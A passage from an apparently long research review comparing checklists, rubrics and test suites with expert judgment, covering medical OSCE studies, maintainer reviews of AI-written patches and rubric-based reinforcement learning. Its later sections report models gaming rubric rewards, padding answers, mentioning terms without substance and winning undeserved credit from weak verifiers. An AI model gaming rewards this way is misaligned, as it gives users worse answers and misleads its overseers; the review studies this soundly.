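The teachers' comments are better evidence that one score influences the other. One teacher, who scored the traits first while thinking aloud, made two pages of comments on them and only one sentence on the overall score. Another, who began with the overall score, had to remind herself that her scores did not have to match. A developer who wants to check a rubric against experts' overall verdicts should therefore collect those verdicts before the experts see the rubric, or collect them from different experts than the ones who score with it.

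### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical schools often test practical skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through timed stations and perform a task at each one, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner scores them with a checklist, an overall rating or both. In this research, an overall rating can be a single grade or a few broad scales, such as efficiency and preparation, so some "global ratings" are closer to a short rubric than to a single judgment.

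In 2015 Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that had used both formats to assess physicians and trainees in simulations. About half the studies involved surgery. The review pooled three kinds of reliability:

| Coefficient | Question it answers | Checklists | Overall ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Do different examiners give the same performance similar scores? | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Inter-item | Do candidates who do well on one item also do well on the others? | 0.66 | 0.92 |
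| Inter-station | Do candidates who do well at one station also do well at the others? | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well using either format. The overall ratings were more consistent across stations, so an examination that uses them needs fewer stations to produce a stable ranking. But more consistent ratings aren't always more accurate. A trainee may be good at suturing and bad at resuscitation, and separate checklists for the two tasks should then give different results. A trainee's confident manner might also impress examiners at every station, which would make the overall ratings more consistent without making them more valid.

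Across 16 of the studies, the correlation between checklist scores and overall ratings was 0.76, so each accounted for about 58% of the variation in the other. Part of the gap is random error. Spearman's formula, with the two inter-rater reliabilities, gives

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{0.76}{\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.78}} \approx 0.96$$

On this estimate, the two formats would rank candidates almost identically if examiners made no random errors. The estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same examiner gives both scores, a mistaken impression can affect both and raise the correlation between them. The three coefficients also come from partly different sets of studies.

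### Why experienced clinicians can score badly

Even with a correlation of 0.76, particular groups can do well on one format and badly on the other. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, family medicine residents and experienced family physicians, 42 people in all. The participants conducted interviews at two psychiatry stations, and examiners scored them with checklists and overall ratings. The experienced physicians had the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

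The usual explanation is that a checklist rewards thoroughness. A student who suspects depression may ask every question on a memorized list and earn a point for each. An experienced physician may recognize the likely problem after a few answers and ask only what would confirm it or rule it out, losing a point for every listed question they sensibly skip. The checklist also ignores the order of the questions and how well the physician responds to the answers. In later research on such interviews, experts spent about a third of the time giving information, showing empathy and summarizing, none of which counts as a question. The researchers wanted to give credit for these things but found the patterns distinguishing experts too subtle to count.

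The result shows a fault in the checklists only if the experienced physicians conducted better interviews. Experience doesn't guarantee skill, as the prediction studies found, and an examiner may give a high rating to someone who merely seems experienced.

Many people in medical education came to believe that checklists can't detect growing expertise. In 2019 Wood and Pugh challenged this in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?* They analyzed 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. The ratings rose while the checklist scores did not at only one station. The other 13 stations showed neither pattern.

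This evidence is much broader than the results from two psychiatry stations, and it refutes the general claim that checklists are insensitive to training. But even the most advanced candidates were residents. Checklist scores could rise throughout training and then fall once physicians have enough experience to take shortcuts, which would make both results correct.

### Evidence from surgery and emergency care

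Regehr and colleagues (1998) found that overall ratings had an advantage over checklists in surgery, using a design that separated the two formats better than most. At each of eight stations, 53 residents performed a simulated operation while two surgeons watched. One surgeon completed a checklist and then gave overall ratings. The other gave only overall ratings, so completing a checklist could not influence those ratings.

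Consistency across stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the ratings given alone. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' overall ratings raised this to 71%. The ratings were no more valid when the surgeon had completed a checklist first, so the checklist added little that an expert had not already considered. The researchers found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the operations' results. This is stronger evidence than a link with level of training because it concerns the quality of the finished work.

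The two formats diverged much more in a Dutch course on emergency care. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) studied 144 residents who each treated one simulated patient. A rater checked whether they had made the critical decisions, such as giving oxygen, correctly and on time, and also rated their overall performance from 1 to 10. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.19.

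Differences between the four cases explain much of this. The average checklist score was between 92% and 96% on three cases but 40% on the fourth, while the overall ratings hardly differed between cases. The published averages and standard deviations imply that about 60% of the variation in checklist scores came from which case a resident got. Among residents who had the same case, the correlation between checklist scores and overall ratings works out to about 0.36.

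The scores were also noisy. When eight raters watched videos of 22 residents, their agreement was 0.30 on whether decisions were correct, 0.39 on whether they were timely and 0.50 on the overall rating. By Spearman's formula, scores this unreliable would correlate at only about 0.4 even if they measured exactly the same skill, as long as their errors were unrelated. The correlation of 0.19 is therefore weak evidence that the formats measure different things. A checklist can still be a poor instrument, however. On three of the cases, most residents made nearly all the critical decisions, so the scores did little to separate them.

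The raters also disagreed about whether some items were relevant, probably because they included surgeons, anesthesiologists and other specialists with different habits. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that rating scales should replace checklists in general. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one course in which each resident treated a single patient.

### Items, raters and tasks

Studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "checklist". Many use items that allow only yes or no, which hides differences in how well someone did each step. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* that a student who works quickly and one who slowly repeats each step until it succeeds can earn the same ticks.

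Items can also allow partial credit. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a final-year examination in which examiners scored each item on two or three levels. Some items covered a group of related actions, and others focused on what mattered most. For example, a candidate could earn 0, 2 or 4 points for exploring the strain on a patient's carer but at most 2 for hand hygiene. Such a checklist gives less credit for thoroughness alone and requires more judgment from the examiner, so it is already partly an overall rating.

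Homer and colleagues recalculated the results, scoring every item 0 or 1 and giving credit on three-level items only for the top level. The variation that checklist scores shared with the overall grade fell from 53% to 51%, and eight candidates, or 3%, got a different result. These small changes fit Dawes's finding that weights make little difference, but eight is about 30% of the number of candidates near the pass mark. The choice of weights may hardly affect the ranking of a whole class but still decide many close cases. Recalculating existing scores can't show how examiners would have behaved with a simpler form.

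The choice of items matters at least as much as how finely examiners score them. An item about a life-or-death decision should separate good candidates from bad ones, unless nearly everyone gets it right, while an item about a routine question may mostly separate candidates who memorized the list from those who did not. If Hodges and colleagues had scored only the questions needed to reach a diagnosis, the experienced physicians might have lost fewer points. But to write such a list, someone must know in advance which questions an expert would need, which is harder for an open interview than for a procedure like putting on surgical gloves.

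Raters also need expertise to use a checklist well. Read and colleagues had 12 raters watch videos of 12 veterinary students at four stations, including suturing and bandaging. Half the raters had experience scoring OSCEs, and half had none. The reliability of their scores across raters and stations was as follows:

| Raters | Checklist | Overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.76 | 0.86 |
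| Inexperienced | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Inexperience reduced the reliability of the checklists more than that of the overall ratings here, even though people often recommend checklists for raters with little expertise. However, the raters always completed the checklist first, so they had thought through each performance in detail before giving the overall ratings. The experienced and inexperienced raters also came from different schools.

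### From human scoring to automated rewards

Neither checklists nor overall ratings are generally more reliable. The sum of many checklist criteria can be as reliable as an overall rating, but a single criterion can be much less reliable than either. Training, experience and the number of stations often matter more than the format. These findings apply more to language models that grade with rubrics than to answer checkers and test suites, because language models can misread criteria as people do.

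The evidence suggests that checklists and overall ratings measure much the same thing when the work is short or the task is fairly standard, and that checklists may undervalue experts who don't need every step. In the surgical study, overall ratings did better where both formats could be compared with independent evaluations of the results. No study here shows that the two formats would agree about a long essay or a large piece of software.

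Even if people's checklist scores correlate highly with overall ratings, an automated reward's scores may not. A person who fills in a checklist sees the whole performance and can adjust the ticks to fit an overall impression, as Sadler says teachers do. Moons and Vandervieren, in *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, identify conflict between the marking scheme's result and the assessor's overall view as one of the main reasons mathematics assessors disagree. A program that checks each item separately doesn't make these adjustments, so its scores could be further from experts' overall ratings than a human examiner's checklist scores.

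Candidates in an examination also differ more than a policy's attempts at one prompt usually do. Suppose the relation between checklist scores and overall ratings stays the same, but the overall ratings vary only $u$ times as much as they did among the candidates. The correlation then falls from $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r$ = 0.76, halving the spread of the overall ratings ($u$ = 0.5) lowers the correlation to 0.50, and quartering it lowers the correlation to 0.28. A checklist that ranks physicians well could therefore be poor at identifying the best of eight similar answers. Some items may stop being useful. For example, correct spelling, which helps to distinguish eighth graders, hardly distinguishes the outputs of current language models.

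Finally, if a developer trained a model to interview patients and scored the interviews with a checklist like the one Hodges and colleagues used, asking any listed question would raise the reward, even one that an experienced physician would have good reason to skip.

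## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

Software allows a more direct comparison than examinations do, because a patch can go through a test suite and then to the person who decides whether to merge it. METR made this comparison in March 2026 with AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified.

METR's *Research Update* had tried the idea on a small scale in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and found none of them ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated, very roughly, that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of work, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken for a whole task.

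### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For the larger study, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues (reported bugs or requested changes). The patches came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

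In the main analysis, METR used reviews only of patches that had passed the tests and counted every failing patch as rejected. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, though the style may sometimes have revealed this. They reviewed different models' patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

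Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If the maintainers were right about the first two kinds, the tests missed the sort of faults they are meant to catch. Only the third reason concerns something the tests never measured.

The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude Opus 4 wrote many more patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the tests but had poor code quality, so maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 and Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing patches in the study (61 and 60), so a reward based on the tests would have scored them almost the same, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

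### Adjusting for strict reviewers

On average, the models' scores were 34.9 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. The models are probably not responsible for the whole gap. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, so they would presumably also reject about a third of equally good patches from a model.

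METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps together imply that about 57.6% of all patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 22.7%:

$$57.6 - 22.7 = 34.9 \qquad\qquad 57.6 - \frac{22.7}{0.68} \approx 24.2$$

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed their tests, or 58% after adjusting for the maintainers' general strictness. They would therefore still reject about 42% for other reasons, a share METR describes as roughly half.

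Many of the rejected human patches were close to mergeable. Maintainers also estimated how far each patch had progressed toward something they would merge, and the human patches averaged about 90%. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of human patches met this standard, but the unadjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers was still large, at 23.8 points.

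The adjustment has weaknesses of its own. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches but never wrongly accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 10% of bad patches by mistake. If $q$ is the share of passing patches that are really good enough to merge, then

$$0.39 = 0.68\,q + 0.10\,(1-q)$$

which gives $q$ = 0.5, compared with 0.58 under METR's assumption. The 68% is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and using those values in place of 68% gives gaps of about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error leaves this uncertainty out. Finally, the maintainers may have recognized some human patches from their own projects and accepted them more readily. That would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

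The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The study had only one maintainer each for Sphinx and pytest, so those gaps could reflect either the project's standards or the individual maintainer's.

The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which all four passing patches in the 2025 study would have needed. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, so they may have misjudged whether some of the code worked.

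By late 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was several generations old, and the study is weak evidence about whether the gap is larger or smaller for newer models. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to be narrowing.

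### Tests that reject working patches

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests, which holds only if correct patches pass them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

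In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify, like the function name get_annotation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in the same function. The description mentioned only one, so models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

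Such tests can reward a model for remembering a project's history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a web framework, had added this parameter in version 4.1.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation after a similar audit, from which the company estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

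METR had looked for wrongly rejected patches and found far fewer. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The 59.4% it reported amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A patch that fails an unfair test may also have other faults that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

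METR's sample of failing patches was also small and not random. Maintainers accepted one of the 27, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%. The correction hardly changes the results at METR's estimate of 3.7%, but at 19% the adjusted gap would fall by about half, to 12 points.

A verifier with a smaller gap is not necessarily better. If a test suite wrongly accepts 20 patches and wrongly rejects 20 others, the errors cancel out in its average score and the gap is zero. But in training, each patch gets its own reward, so all 40 errors could make the policy worse.

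### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, is an attempt to reduce both kinds of error. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and turned their standards for merging into criteria that a computer can apply. Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of check:

| What the maintainer wants | How the grader checks it |
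|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs tests; for complex tasks, a language model can first adapt them to the patch's function names or error messages |
| It doesn't break existing code, and it follows build and style rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| Its new tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| It changes only what it needs to | Limits which files and how many lines can change |
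| The code suits the project | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

Adapting the tests would help with a case like get_annotation, but a language model that changes too much could let a bad patch pass.

To check a task's grader, Cognition has the task's writer first try to earn a passing grade with a wrong or incomplete patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The writer then creates a valid patch that differs from the reference solution, to see whether the criteria are too rigid. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, also looks for ways to cheat. Next, the writer creates four patches of different quality, whose scores should span 0 to 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random selection themselves.

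This process should catch many errors, but it relies mainly on the people who wrote or reviewed the criteria. Lu and colleagues don't report a blind test like METR's, in which maintainers judge new patches without seeing the grades. Including human patches that the projects had merged could show how strict the grader is. Lu and colleagues do report that, in an analysis of models' attempts, FrontierCode had an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere they apply the 81% to false positives and false negatives together, and they don't explain who decided which grades were wrong.

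Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a programmer should infer. If the task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a thorough patch fixes both. This seems to raise OpenAI's complaint again about tests for things the description omits. The difference is whether a competent programmer could work out the requirement from the existing code, and deciding that takes expert judgment.

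In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding cases that the merged changes had overlooked. One merged change contained a security vulnerability. The benchmark's standard is therefore sometimes higher than what maintainers apply in their daily work, and they might have merged a patch that fails it.

At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The share of patches that a maintainer would merge is probably somewhat higher than these scores, because a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for lesser faults.

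Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's own coding model by citing its 50.0% score on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and dropped from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, fell just as sharply, from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the improvement from Cognition's training carried over to the harder tasks, and SWE-2's drop doesn't suggest that Cognition had tuned it to the older criteria.

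### What reverts show about quality

Maintainers' rejections and FrontierCode's criteria are both predictions about how code will turn out. If these predictions are right, companies that merge large amounts of AI-written code should eventually have trouble with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

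Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, and it also counts against the expectation that the problems maintainers complain about would quickly lead to broken software.

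However, the revert share is misleadingly low when output is growing. Suppose developers always undo 2% of changes three months after merging them. If they merge 1,000 changes in January, they will make 20 reverts in April. If they make 1,500 pull requests in April, those 20 reverts are only 1.3% of that month's total, even though the quality of the changes is the same. He and colleagues note that growth dilutes the share, and they estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

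More importantly, developers revert a change when someone notices a problem serious enough to justify undoing it, which is often the case when a patch breaks other code. The jsonschema patch would not be reverted for this reason, because its warnings look right to the user until someone changes where the function prints them. Even then, a programmer would probably fix the remaining lines and leave the patch in place. The harm would be extra work on a later change, which He and colleagues did not measure. Their result is therefore somewhat relevant to METR's rejections for bugs and breakage, but almost irrelevant to those for code quality.

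The result also doesn't show that passing tests is enough. Unlike the models in METR's study, the company's developers could revise their work after feedback, and people still reviewed most of the changes. The low revert share reflects that whole process, including any problems the reviewers caught.

But human review was becoming less thorough. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human review, some faults that would once have led to a revert may go unnoticed. The company's merge rate stayed fairly steady, but it is a weaker measure of quality than it used to be because approval had become easier to get.

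*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar change in public code from 224 other organizations, mostly AI developers. In June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with traceable AI use, and 46% as many on the rest.

A better test of the maintainers' predictions would measure how hard the code is to change later. He and colleagues cite conflicting results. In one controlled experiment, developers who took over code that others had written with AI found it no harder to maintain, while other studies found that AI tools made code more complex or left more problems for later. None of these studies separately examined patches that passed their tests but that a maintainer rejected for code quality. Researchers could give other programmers either these patches or accepted ones, ask them to make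 the next change, and compare how long it took and how many bugs they introduced.

The result might depend on whether a person or an AI agent makes the next change. In 2025 METR raised the possibility that documentation and formatting will matter less when agents maintain the code, since agents remember more and type faster than people. It considered this somewhat unlikely because such standards seem useful in any large project. But METR noted in its 2026 study that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code. If they do, a developer who trains a model on today's standards would need new verdicts from maintainers.

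## What training on rubrics does to quality

FrontierCode's criteria may work well for identifying mergeable patches from models that never trained on those criteria. If a developer trains a model with the same criteria as a reward, the model learns to produce whatever meets them, and the criteria may no longer distinguish good patches from bad ones.

Suppose half of a model's answers about a drug mention the maximum dose, and 80% of those are accurate, compared with 40% of the rest. A grader who prefers answers that mention the dose will usually pick an accurate one. Training then rewards mentioning the dose until every answer does. If the model has only learned to add a sentence, 60% of its answers are accurate, the same as before. But because every answer now meets the criterion, meeting it is no longer a sign of accuracy.

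A rubric that agrees with experts on ordinary outputs can still be a poor reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rubric Dropout* how Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 with learned reward models. As training kept raising the reward, a more trusted score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways rubric training can go wrong. The verifier may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. Every 25 training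 steps, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded Qwen's answers to 300 other prompts with the same kind of rubric.

Their main measure, the exploitation rate, looks only at criteria that the policy has just started to meet according to the training verifier:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

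| Subject | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in the medical run, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was undeserved by the end of training. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the policy reached 0.316 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own scores didn't show the problem, because they kept rising until almost the end of training.

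The undeserved credit that remained with GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts on single criteria with those of medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the three reference models. The reference models may therefore have been wrong on some of the criteria where GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with them.

The verifiers made three kinds of error, which one criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Of the errors, 36.0% came from accepting part of a requirement, as when a verifier credits an answer that describes the increase but not the dilution. Another 34.6% came from inferring something the answer never states, as when a verifier reads this explanation into an answer that merely calls mild anemia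 normal in pregnancy. The remaining 29.4% came from matching too loosely, as when a verifier accepts any mention of blood changes in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A policy can also meet more criteria and still write worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the three reference models compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

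| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria about what to include, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about what to avoid, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead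 someone.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational because nobody trained a policy on rubrics with a different balance. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting, so the results could vary between runs. The judges were models. Their grades on single criteria were checked against experts' verdicts, but their overall preferences were not.

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline. Judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual correctness score also depended on the number of errors, not the share of claims that were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that when a policy met more of the criteria about what to include, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. A longer answer could therefore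 lose points for factual correctness even if its claims were no more likely to be false. The number of false claims still matters, though, because a patient could act on one of the extra ones.

On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this fits HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of the weight to things to avoid. But the smaller decline must have another cause, such as the different prompts, because the policy had trained on the other rubrics and the rubric-free judges were given neither set.

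### Testing the explanation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in three separate training runs for each method, then tested possible causes. After Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's criteria for individual prompts rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a second set of criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the model answered with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

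Before training began, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and mentioning another medical term.

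Next, they changed one part of the training at a time:

| Reward used in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, but one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that also fail for specified faults | 36.8 |
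| No training | 54.1 |

Cutting the answers' length by 42% hardly improved their quality, so length was mostly a symptom of the problem. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss, even when their wording stayed the same. In an all-or-nothing group, the policy earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group, so an easy point can't make up for a missed emergency.

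The result qualifies Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. A rubric that mostly lists things to include does less damage when the policy can't earn separate points for each one. But the best of these rewards still left the policy 17 points below the original model, so the weighted sum isn't the whole cause. Points still add up across groups, and the policy's answers remained about three times as long as the original model's.

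The paper's two rubric-free judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, disagreed sharply in science, which is also a reason for caution about relying on models for the verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in about 1% of science comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. The choice of judge almost entirely determined whether rubric training appeared to have greatly improved the science policy or ruined it. In medicine, both judges preferred the original model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro choosing it in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In creative and other writing, both nearly always preferred the trained policy.

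Results were also mixed on tests that need no judge. Training on the weighted sum lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 62.6. Training on science rubrics raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, from 41.1 to 44.7. Gunjal and colleagues also found gains on GPQA-Diamond. These gains suggest that a policy can learn something useful from rubrics beyond how to satisfy them.

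Training on rubrics does not always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy trained on expert-edited criteria for following complex instructions raised its rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became 33% shorter. The researchers chose the best version of the policy using the same prompts they used to measure its score, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, judges working without a rubric slightly preferred policies trained with a rubric to policies trained only on measures of document retrieval, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

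### A comparison by human experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to write research plans and had human experts judge the results. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of several thousand machine learning papers. During training, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them against the criteria.

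Twenty-five experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans by the trained and original models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each had up to 45 minutes per judgment. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgments, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. Its plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

All three experts agreed in 33 cases, and they chose the trained model in 31 of them. Independent choices would produce almost the same split. If every expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, all three would prefer it for 0.7³ = 34% of goals and the original for 0.3³ = 3%. The experts clearly liked the trained model's plans better on average, but there is little sign that they agreed about which plans had improved. A panel of models that graded the same plans had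 a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus.

The experts' answers to narrower questions resemble the ratings in the medical study. They thought the trained model's plan met the goal's requirements better in 77.1% of comparisons and was sounder in 72.5%, but clearer to carry out in only 43.7% and more feasible in only 36.4%. In both studies, rubric training made the work more complete and more complicated. The experts still favored the resulting research plans overall, whereas the model judges rated the resulting medical advice worse overall.

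That difference may be reasonable. A graduate student who will spend months on a project can use a thorough plan and skip unnecessary steps, while a parent with a sick baby needs to see the important advice first. But Goel and colleagues also trained differently. They penalized plans longer than 750 words, and they gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, one of which was to have no overlooked flaws. This requirement resembles the all-or-nothing groups that helped in medicine. The length limit alone is a less convincing explanation, because shorter answers helped so little in medicine.

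Goel and colleagues also used the policy from step 100 because, after about 120 steps, the frozen copy's scores kept rising but those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, stopped rising with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, and the experts might have liked them less. The studies differ in all these ways and in their judges, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

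### Random and exploitable errors

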